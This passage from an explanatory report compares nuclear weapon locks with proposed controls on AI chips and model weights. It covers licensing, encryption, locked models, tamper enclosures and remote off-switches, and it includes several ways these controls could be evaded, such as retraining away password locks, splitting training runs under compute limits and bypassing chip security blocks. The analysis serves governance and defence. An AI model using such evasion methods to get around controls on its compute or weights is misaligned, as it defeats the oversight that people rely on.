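Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative and found no prototype. Open questions include who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory does not answer. The last question is another case of the always/never problem. If silence counts as refusal, an attacker who can cut off one signatory can stop every run, but if it counts as consent after a deadline, the attacker can get a dangerous run approved by cutting off whoever is likely to object.

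Requiring fewer signatures would help safe runs get approved on time. Suppose there are seven signatories, and each has a 95% chance of approving a safe run on time, independently of the others. All seven will sign on time for only 70% of safe runs, but at least five will for 99.6%. However, if only five signatures are required, a run can go ahead despite two well-founded objections.

Sastry and colleagues warn that multiparty control, while making it harder for one developer to act alone, could give enormous power to every party with a veto. They note that well-meant veto rights in other fields have blocked desirable progress, including progress toward the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve. A veto-holder could also demand an unrelated concession in exchange for its signature. A five-of-seven rule would reduce these dangers because no single party could block an action by refusing to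 sign.

Another way to avoid delay is to approve some jobs in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that authorities could sign a specific workload as safe, such as running one model with particular safeguards, and chips would always accept it. The approval could not be revoked, so the chips would keep accepting the job even if someone later found a way around the safeguards. The proposal leaves open who would have the power to sign.

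### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing limits how much work a chip can do before its owner needs fresh permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work.

1. A license provider, such as a regulator, writes a short message that names one chip, a license number and an amount of computation, and signs it with a private key.
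2. The owner loads the message onto the chip, which checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter.
3. The chip checks that the license names this chip, so that one license can't serve a thousand of them.
4. It also checks that the license number is higher than the last one it accepted, which blocks a replay.
5. If everything matches, the chip adds the allowance to a meter and runs until it has used the allowance up. Then it stops or slows down. In one version that Ansari describes, it drops to 1% of its normal performance.

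A chip's license expires unless the regulator renews it, whereas a nuclear weapon stays unlocked once it has been unlocked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore calls licensing a controllable "pause button". The pause is slow, because a chip with a month's allowance can run for another month after the regulator decides to stop it.

Shorter licenses give tighter control but require more renewals. A cluster of 100,000 chips on weekly licenses would need 5.2 million renewals a year. A computer could easily sign that many, but officials could not review each one, so in practice the regulator would be approving customers rather than individual jobs.

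The choice of what to meter matters too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) notes that all AI chips can count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace their work. O'Gara and colleagues report that cycles are fairly hard to tamper with and track the amount of training reasonably well. But each chip counts only its own cycles, and ten thousand chips with one day's allowance each can do as much work as a hundred chips running for a hundred days. Unless something else limits how many chips can work together, a regulator who licenses thousands of small jobs has also licensed one very large one.

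Intel already sells something similar with Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. For AI chips, the 2024 design is meant to be deployed within a year, ideally through a firmware update to chips already sold. Ansari is less optimistic and rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. The two timetables are for different levels of security, since a firmware update is quick but protects less against an owner who is willing to tamper with the chip.

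### Weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

A developer can encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights by running the model in an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including the cloud operator's software, cannot read. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures it lists and proposes applying it during fine-tuning as well as everyday use.

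Before a developer sends a decryption key, the machine produces an attestation, which is a report on the software it has loaded, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer can check the report remotely and send the decryption key only if the hardware is genuine and the software is as expected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar check in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which release the keys for a protected session only after the attestation passes.

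Ansari reports that this protection does not yet work across several AI chips at once, but the source for that claim dates from 2024. The Blackwell study, from August 2026, describes systems that also encrypt the links between chips. Protecting a training cluster of many thousands of chips is a larger job. Lost speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using this protection when running models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports that encrypting the link between processor and AI chip reduces performance by less than 7% for a small language model and almost not at all for a larger one.

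The weak point is the chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that encrypting it would slow every calculation too much, so the weights are stored there unencrypted, protected by rules about which programs may read them. A thief who gets past those rules doesn't need the key. Ansari adds that confidential computing products generally don't try to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and that researchers repeatedly found holes in an earlier Intel version. PAL designers also worried that thieves would bypass the lock.

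Encrypted weights would restrain a developer only if someone outside the company held the key or an essential share of it. A developer that keeps the key can run the model at any time, much as Minuteman crews before 1977 could unlock their own missiles. Vendors sell confidential computing for a different purpose, to protect a developer or a customer from thieves and from the cloud operator.

### Models that withhold an ability

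The fourth kind of lock is trained into the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early work from 2024, in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Anyone with the weights could remove this lock by training the model further on a few examples, without learning the password. For this reason, *Locket* (2025), a method for locking features of a hosted chatbot, assumes that users never get the weights.

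El Feghali and colleagues tried to build a lock that still works after the weights are published. Their key is a list of swaps that moves about 5% of a model's weights to different positions. Without the key, the published model works normally but lacks the restricted ability. Making the swaps turns the same weights into a second model that has the ability. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, so the method can't lock a model that already exists. The extra training can be as little as about 5% of the original training.

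They tested it on models with 180 million and 650 million weights, which are far too small to have dangerous abilities, so the tests used harmless stand-ins for those abilities. In one test, the smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. An attacker without the key who trained the public version on half of the biographies recovered nothing about the other half. Applying part of the key barely helped until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

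These are good results for a first attempt, but the lock differs from a PAL in ways that favor the attacker. Nothing checks the key, and a wrong one produces a model that doesn't work, so nothing can limit how many keys an attacker tries on a private copy. Training also left traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves, though not where it moves them. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security. If the key for a published model leaks, the developer can't change the lock on copies already downloaded.

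In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead added small modules to a network and trained it so that knowledge of each restricted subject collected mostly in its own module. A company hosting the model can then switch a module on for approved users and off for everyone else. A developer can also delete the module before publishing the weights, so there is no key for anyone to steal.

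Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model resisted attempts to retrain the missing ability about as well as a model that had never seen the data on that subject. Making five separate models by leaving out data would have taken five times as much computing. The attackers in this test had only about half a million tokens (word fragments) per subject, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

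Turning the modules off also left some restricted knowledge in the model. When only half the training data had labels, the model with its modules off predicted restricted text about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Models trained without the labeled data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Some of the remaining ability is probably general skill with language, and in tests with full labels, the separation improved as models grew to 5 billion weights. Nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models, or when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

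### Fable and Mythos

Today the main lock is the hosting company's server. Users send requests to it, and the weights stay with the company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable was for general use, and its safeguards sent requests on certain subjects, including some harmless ones, to a weaker model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

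The November versions keep this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. Anthropic therefore checks both who is asking and what the request is about, then releases either the strong model's answer or a substitute.

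This type of lock is much more flexible than a lock on a chip. The company can read a request and partly judge its purpose, and it can tighten a safeguard or withdraw a customer's access without recalling anything. But the safeguards work only while the model stays on servers the company controls. Someone who stole the weights would have the abilities of Mythos without applying for access. The company also sets the rules, applies them and holds the weights, without needing the outside consent that multiparty control would require.

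### Computation and purpose

A PAL controls one function, so whoever releases the code knows what the code will be used for. A chip can measure how much computation it does but not the purpose, so its measurements would not distinguish a weather forecast from a vaccine study or a model for designing weapons.

Ansari reports that classifiers using signs from chips and data centers, such as power draw and network traffic, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not distinguish dangerous training from other training.

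The amount of computation is a rough measure of a model's danger, and Ansari lists several ways around a limit based on it. Fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. A developer could also split training into smaller jobs, as in a theoretical example that divides the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM into 58 jobs of 10²² each. A limit low enough to catch all of these would also interrupt a great deal of ordinary research.

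### Chips without locks

President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons that his own government controlled, and the work still took more than a decade. AI chips belong to companies in many countries, and the ones already sold would keep running without a license unless their owners accepted an update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could also combine compliant chips with chips that lack the mechanism in one cluster.

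Old chips should matter less over time for the largest training runs, because the computing used in those runs has doubled about every six months. They would remain useful for running or fine-tuning stolen weights, which takes far less computing. A thief with one decrypted copy of a model can make any number of unlocked copies, whereas breaking the lock on a chip unlocks only that chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to tamper with thousands of chips individually.

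The U.S. Congress is debating a more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smuggling to China. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade group had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it.

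Location tracking is not a PAL, because a chip that reports its location doesn't need anyone's permission to run. The strictest option in the bill would have chips send out location signals. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such signals are trustworthy only if each chip holds a secret key its owner can't extract. Chips built to that standard would, however, already have some of the secure hardware that licensing needs.

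## Limited tries, tamper response and remote disabling

A secret key inside a chip is safe only if the chip can resist attack by an owner with a laboratory. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with weapons that an enemy might capture, so they added features that make a weapon useless when someone attacks its lock. A limited-try lockout disables the weapon after too many wrong codes, and a tamper response disables it if someone breaks through its covering. Command disable lets custodians disable the weapon themselves, for instance when a base is about to be captured.

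### Guessing against a limit

A code of *n* digits has 10ⁿ possible values. A thief who knows nothing about the code and makes *k* different guesses succeeds with probability *k*/10ⁿ. No public account gives the number of tries a PAL allows, so the table uses three plausible numbers.

| Code length | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
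| 6 digits | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

A thief with unlimited tries can guess a four-digit code in little more than a day, but if the lock allows only five tries, 1,999 thieves out of 2,000 will fail. Adding two digits to the code reduces a thief's chance of guessing it as much as allowing one-hundredth as many tries, so designers can trade code length against the number of tries. Strong links, the switches that guard against accidents, involve the same tradeoff. Modern ones take a 24-bit signal and lock up at the first wrong bit, while some older ones allowed repeated tries and needed 47 bits.

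The formula only covers blind guesses. If two officers each know half of a six-digit code and a thief bribes one of them, five tries at the other half have a 1 in 200 chance of success. Capturing more weapons also improves the thief's odds. With five tries at each of 100 weapons that have independent four-digit codes, a thief has about a 5% chance of opening at least one. If all the weapons share a code, the chance is about the same, but one correct guess opens every weapon that has not already locked itself.

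The limit also has to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose a frightened crew mistypes the code 1 time in 20. With one try allowed, 1 weapon in 20 disables itself just when its owners need it. With three, only 1 in 8,000 does, while the thief's odds of guessing the code triple. A few extra tries therefore add little risk, though they don't help a crew that received the wrong code and keeps typing it.

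Model weights encrypted with a 256-bit key don't need a limit on guesses, because the key has about as many possible values as a 77-digit code. Shorter secrets, such as the PIN an official uses to approve a training run, still need a limit, and the hardware that holds the secret has to count the guesses.

### What happens when someone attacks a PAL

In 1961 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began work on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its lock. In 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser doubted that any existing lock could defeat an organized seizure, and he identified this kind of protection as what was missing. By 1964 Livermore's engineers had shown that the approach worked.

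Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that PALs in categories D and F used the finished design, in which too many false codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would leave the weapon permanently inoperative. They reported a belief that even a thief with drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. In *Survival* the same year, Dan Caldwell described a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon that caused irreparable damage if anyone pierced it.

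| PAL type | Limited tries | Tamper response | Command disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock, category A | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Category B | Later models | Not listed | Not listed |
| Category C | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Category D | Yes | Yes | Yes, by code |
| Category F | Yes | Yes | Probably, as it resembles D |

How the weapon disables itself is less certain. Don Cotter of Sandia wrote that there were both violent and nonviolent methods. According to one unconfirmed report, the violent method deforms the plutonium core so nobody can reuse it without remachining it. A single source suggests that custodians can disable some PALs remotely.

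Governments without such a feature had to improvise. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiter missiles there if anyone tried to launch them without President Kennedy's permission. France reportedly detonated a nuclear device in Algeria during the generals' revolt against President de Gaulle, to keep the rebels from getting it.

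### Denying the weapon to its owner

A weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the weapons plant for reassembly, so its owner can't use it again in a war that lasts days. An enemy commando who reached a storage site could do a great deal of damage by entering wrong codes. The disabling code in category D restricts deliberate disabling to people who know the code, but the lockout gives nearly the same power to anyone who can reach the keypad.

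The tamper sensors could give an enemy another way to disable the weapon. They reportedly react to X-rays, which a thief might use to look inside it. Nuclear explosions also emit X-rays, and planners have considered using them to stop incoming warheads. If such a burst set off the tamper response, a defender could disable the warheads without hitting them. The designers therefore had to make the sensors detect tampering without reacting to an enemy's defenses.

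These features favor "never" over "always". This tradeoff makes most sense for weapons an enemy might capture, such as a shell near the front, because the owner would lose the use of a captured weapon anyway.

### Enclosures for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a similar defense, called flexHEG. It puts an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that checks how the first one is used. If anyone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports about their use. It can also blow thousands of microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

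Whether the enclosure should destroy the chip depends on the enclosure's purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a seal that shows signs of opening is enough if inspectors visit and misuse need not be stopped immediately. To enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the guarantee processor. Otherwise, the owner could cut out that processor and keep using the chip.

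A fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls could detect a break-in, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage manipulation and sudden temperature changes, with a battery to keep them working if someone cut the power. If the system detected tampering, charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing designs, whereas the microscopic fuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

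Heat makes the enclosure harder to design. A single Nvidia B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the enclosure must let heat out without weakening the barrier. The holes needed for air cooling or the pipes needed for liquid cooling could let an attacker's tools in. One enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip. But the more chips it holds, the sooner one will need repair, and that requires opening the enclosure, which defeats its purpose.

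False alarms are expensive if the tamper response destroys the chip. If 1 in 1,000 chips had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year, which an operator could probably tolerate. It would be much worse if a single event set off many sensors at once. For example, if the sensors react to temperature, one cooling failure might destroy a whole room of chips.

The flexHEG proposal keeps the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Someone with physical access to a chip could already destroy it by force, so a self-destruct that works only at close range gives a saboteur little new power.

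The enclosures may not keep out a government. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the four devices with the highest rating under a US standard for cryptographic hardware, but they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attacker who wants to train a large model has to unlock thousands of chips.

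### Permission that expires

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the defense into the chip. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls something simple but essential, such as which way a packet of data goes.

The blocks use a form of offline licensing in which each block has its own allowance, instead of one meter for the whole chip. Every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, and a block without an allowance doesn't work. To get one, the block sends a random number to whoever authorizes the chip's use, usually through the chip's owner, and accepts only a license signed for that number. Each request has a different number, so an old license can't be reused.

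A thief who wants to use the chip without a license has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker can bypass a block safely 99.9% of the time, the chance of doing so 10,000 times in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. That many blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip.

That calculation assumes that each attempt can fail separately. A flaw in a shared design would open every block at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. In one, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits. Each monthly license must supply 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper knows at most half of the secret and has to guess around 25 bits. The block imposes one-second delays instead of locking up after too many wrong guesses. Petrie estimates that a forgery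 would take 2²⁵ seconds, or about a year.

This looks too optimistic. If the attacker can request a new selection after each failure, every bit has a 3 in 4 chance of being right, because the attacker either knows it or guesses it. All 50 bits would be right about once in 1.8 million tries, and that many tries would take three to six weeks, depending on how the delays add up. Even then, the attacker would unlock only one block for one month.

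Petrie chose expiring licenses over a stop signal because a stop signal works only if it reaches the chip. A stolen chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Whoever holds it controls what information reaches it, so they can block a stop signal, but they can't forge the renewal it needs to keep working. The flexHEG proposal calls expiring licenses the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

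Nuclear planners could hardly accept the same rule. If weapons disabled themselves whenever they lost contact with headquarters, an enemy could disarm the country by cutting its communications. Chip owners would face a milder version of this risk, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Someone who destroyed every copy of the authorizer's keys would disable all the chips permanently, so the keys need backups in several places. But each backup is another copy to steal, the dilemma Cotter described for PAL codes. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to use the keys together and giving different batches of chips different keys.

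Under the flexHEG proposal, a chip that misses a license renewal could still run small jobs and any workload that authorities have approved in advance. A hospital, for example, could keep running an approved model while it sorted out its license.

### Nvidia's objections and the bills in Congress

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips contained a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The company denied it. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer wrote that the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar depends on the chips.

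Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarizes how the company distinguishes hardware controls from features like remotely wiping a lost phone. The phone's owner can turn off remote wiping, and its maker can patch flaws in it, but neither is possible with a control fixed in hardware.

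The objection about patching is the hardest to answer. Petrie's main design wires the authorizer's public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can change it, but a flaw in that circuit would also last as long as the chip. Nvidia's objection to secret controls is weaker against flexHEG, whose design would be public and open to audit. Requiring several parties to approve each license would also reduce the risk that one official or thief could control the switch.

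Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the location-tracking bill, say they don't want kill switches either. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

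On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders could release the package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it.

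None of the three would disable a chip, even one the government had traced to a data center in China. The Chip Security Act would also require the Commerce Department to study further security methods, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes, so stronger controls could come up again.

Nvidia has moved toward tracking its chips without a law requiring it. On November 30 it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The Senate has also passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Whistleblowers need no special hardware and can report a chip even if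 someone has defeated its tracking.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government can already have a model switched off without any of this hardware. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

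This was command disable by legal order. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and complied with the order. The company could restore the models once the government allowed it, whereas a disabled warhead has to go back to a factory. Such an order is easier to give because it is easy to reverse. Anyone who relied on the models still went without them for nearly three weeks, and an order given by mistake or for a bad reason would have caused the same interruption.

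### Copied weights

An order like this cannot reach a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. A developer can't build an enforceable expiry date into the weights, because whoever runs the model supplies both the software and the clock. A developer that has published its weights can take down the download page, but people who already have the file can keep using it.

Encryption can help if the developer uses it before copies spread. Under the flexHEG proposal, weights would leave a chip only in encrypted form. Destroying every copy of the key would then disable every encrypted copy of the model, but would not affect unencrypted copies that had already spread.

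## Central unlock codes or crew-held launch capability

An order to stop using an AI model works only if whoever holds a copy obeys. Nuclear-armed states faced a similar problem when they decided whether launch crews should need an unlock code from headquarters. Requiring a code prevents a crew from launching without orders, but it also prevents the crew from retaliating if an attack destroys headquarters before the code is sent. The Soviet Union chose central control, while for much of the Cold War many American crews held everything they needed to launch.

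### The General Staff's codes

In Russia, as in the Soviet Union before it, the General Staff, which plans and directs military operations, holds the codes that unblock nuclear weapons. It can reportedly also launch some missiles without their crews. Bruce Blair told the New York Times in 1993 that many Russian missiles, both in silos and on mobile launchers, could fire automatically on a broadcast order. An early step toward this was Signal, a system begun in 1967 to let headquarters send missile units any of 30 prepared orders.

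The usual explanation is that Soviet leaders feared disloyal officers. A commander with usable nuclear weapons could start a war against the leadership's wishes, or threaten the leadership itself. Keeping the codes in Moscow reduced both dangers, as long as the General Staff stayed loyal. Remote launch also prevented a crew from blocking a valid order by refusing it.

The drawback is that an enemy has only a few headquarters to destroy. This worried Soviet leaders more in the 1980s, when the United States was developing submarine-launched missiles accurate enough to threaten command bunkers. A submarine near the coast could fire them with much less warning than the half hour or so a missile from American soil would give.

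### What American crews held

Minuteman crews stopped holding their unlock code in 1977, but submarine crews kept the physical ability to launch for another two decades. Knight-Boyle writes that the Pentagon removed that ability completely only in 1997, when it finished installing a lock called the Trident Coded Control Device. He cites a Pentagon report from February 1995 for this, so 1997 may be the planned date.

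American planners worried less about disloyalty than about a surprise attack that killed the president or cut him off from the forces. Submarines increased this worry because they are hard to reach. A captain who hears nothing cannot easily tell whether a transmitter has failed or Washington has been destroyed, and a code kept on shore might never reach the submarine.

### Permission in advance

Leaving the equipment with the crews gave officers the ability to fire, but not the right to do so without an order. Predelegation gave some commanders that right in advance. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe the instructions that followed President Eisenhower's authorization of May 22, 1957. The armed forces could use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances if there was no time for a decision by the president or anyone empowered to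 act for him.

The policy began with air defense. In April 1956, according to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against enemy bombers attacking American territory. The United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. Eisenhower had suggested to his advisers that a commander who saw bombers on radar about to attack would use every weapon he had.

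Instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1959 went further by allowing certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. Eisenhower wrote parts of the text himself and asked his defense secretary to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

Feaver and Geers compare predelegation with two other ways to prepare for the president's death. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president and congressional leaders to the cabinet, but an attack on Washington could kill most of these people, and few of them would know the war plans. Military command could instead pass to the defense secretary and down through the senior officers. This order would soon depart from the legal line, and as communications failed and recovered, several people might each believe they were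 in charge. With predelegation, the orders come from an elected president, who can take the authority back once communications return. It is also nearly free, while a network that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build one at all.

Predelegation does not work if a coded lock prevents the commander from acting, so a commander who is cut off from Washington must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain.

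The main remaining safeguards are the commander's integrity and his reading of the instructions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. That would have been a first strike based on his own judgment of Soviet intentions, whereas Eisenhower's instructions were for responding to attacks.

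Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons. A crew has very little time to shoot down a bomber, and defensive warheads would mostly explode over the United States or Canada. A mistaken explosion there would create less pressure for escalation than one on Soviet soil.

### From Furtherance to 1992

President Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about them within days of his inauguration. Bundy wrote that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative.

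The broadest known orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if only one of the two had attacked, and even if it had used no nuclear weapons.

In October 1968 all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he agreed. Under the revision, commanders could direct the response at either country alone and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. The revision also split the instructions into two documents.

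Later cuts to predelegation are harder to trace. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and in 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the remaining provisions. The last known delegation allowed the head of North American air defense to use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, but only under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Knight-Boyle dates its end to 1992, but Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any predelegation still exists.

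General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better technology helped them act on this. Once satellites and radars could give warning and communications could carry a president's order within minutes, there was less reason to delegate the decision in advance.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union could not rely on its crews to retaliate if Moscow was destroyed, because they lacked the codes. It therefore built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. Perimeter uses command rockets that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Six of the rockets' seven test flights succeeded, and the other partly succeeded.

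Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described how the system decides whether to act:

1. A senior official has to switch it on, which would happen only in a crisis.
2. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether the links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders.
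4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether the Dead Hand system could launch missiles automatically. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said it would launch every missile automatically. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a former Communist Party official responsible for arms policy, said in 1993 that Dead Hand was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version and that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

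If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the system he described as real. Perhaps the Soviets rejected the automatic version and built a similar one with human operators, and some witnesses confused the two. Later accounts support this. The researcher Pavel Podvig says the system needs a human to act before it can launch, and the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers who would have to decide whether to launch. Blair described an automated system in 1993 but was calling it semi-automatic by 2007.

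On this reading, Perimeter is a form of predelegation in which sensors, rather than a commander, determine whether the conditions are met. It also depends on central control, because three officers can order a nationwide retaliation only if the missiles launch in response to a broadcast. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but crews still had to carry out the orders.

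Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is a serious argument because the pressure to launch before missiles land is one of the main dangers in nuclear command. However, an accidental explosion and a communications failure together could leave the decision to three officers underground who knew very little about what had happened.

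### When another check is worth adding

A simple model helps to explain why the two countries chose differently. A further check is worth adding when the expected loss it prevents from unauthorized use is greater than the expected loss it causes by blocking valid orders:

(*u* − *u*′) × *U* > *v* × *b* × *B*

- *u* and *u*′ are the yearly chances of unauthorized use without and with the check.
- *U* is the loss from one unauthorized use.
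- *v* is the yearly chance that the release authority gives a valid order.
- *b* is the chance that the check blocks that order.
- *B* is the loss if it does.

Suppose the check is an unlock code that a second headquarters sends separately from the order, and that it reduces the yearly chance of unauthorized use from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a valid order is 1 in 1,000, and that an unauthorized use and a failure to carry out a valid order each count as a loss of 100 points. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.00018 × 100, or 0.018 points a year.

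The loss caused by requiring a central unlock code depends on how long the crew can wait for it. If the code takes five minutes to arrive on average, and arrival times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that it arrives too late is *e*<sup>−*t*/5</sup>, where *t* is the number of minutes the crew can wait.

| Minutes available | Chance the code is late | Yearly loss added | Yearly loss prevented | Add the check? |
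|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.0018 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 10 | 13.5% | 0.0135 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 5 | 36.8% | 0.0368 | 0.018 | No |

The better choice between central unlock codes and crew-held launch capability depends on how much time a country has to launch, and it changes at about eight and a half minutes. A country can therefore use stricter locks if it gets more warning or makes its missiles hard enough to destroy that it can wait to launch them.

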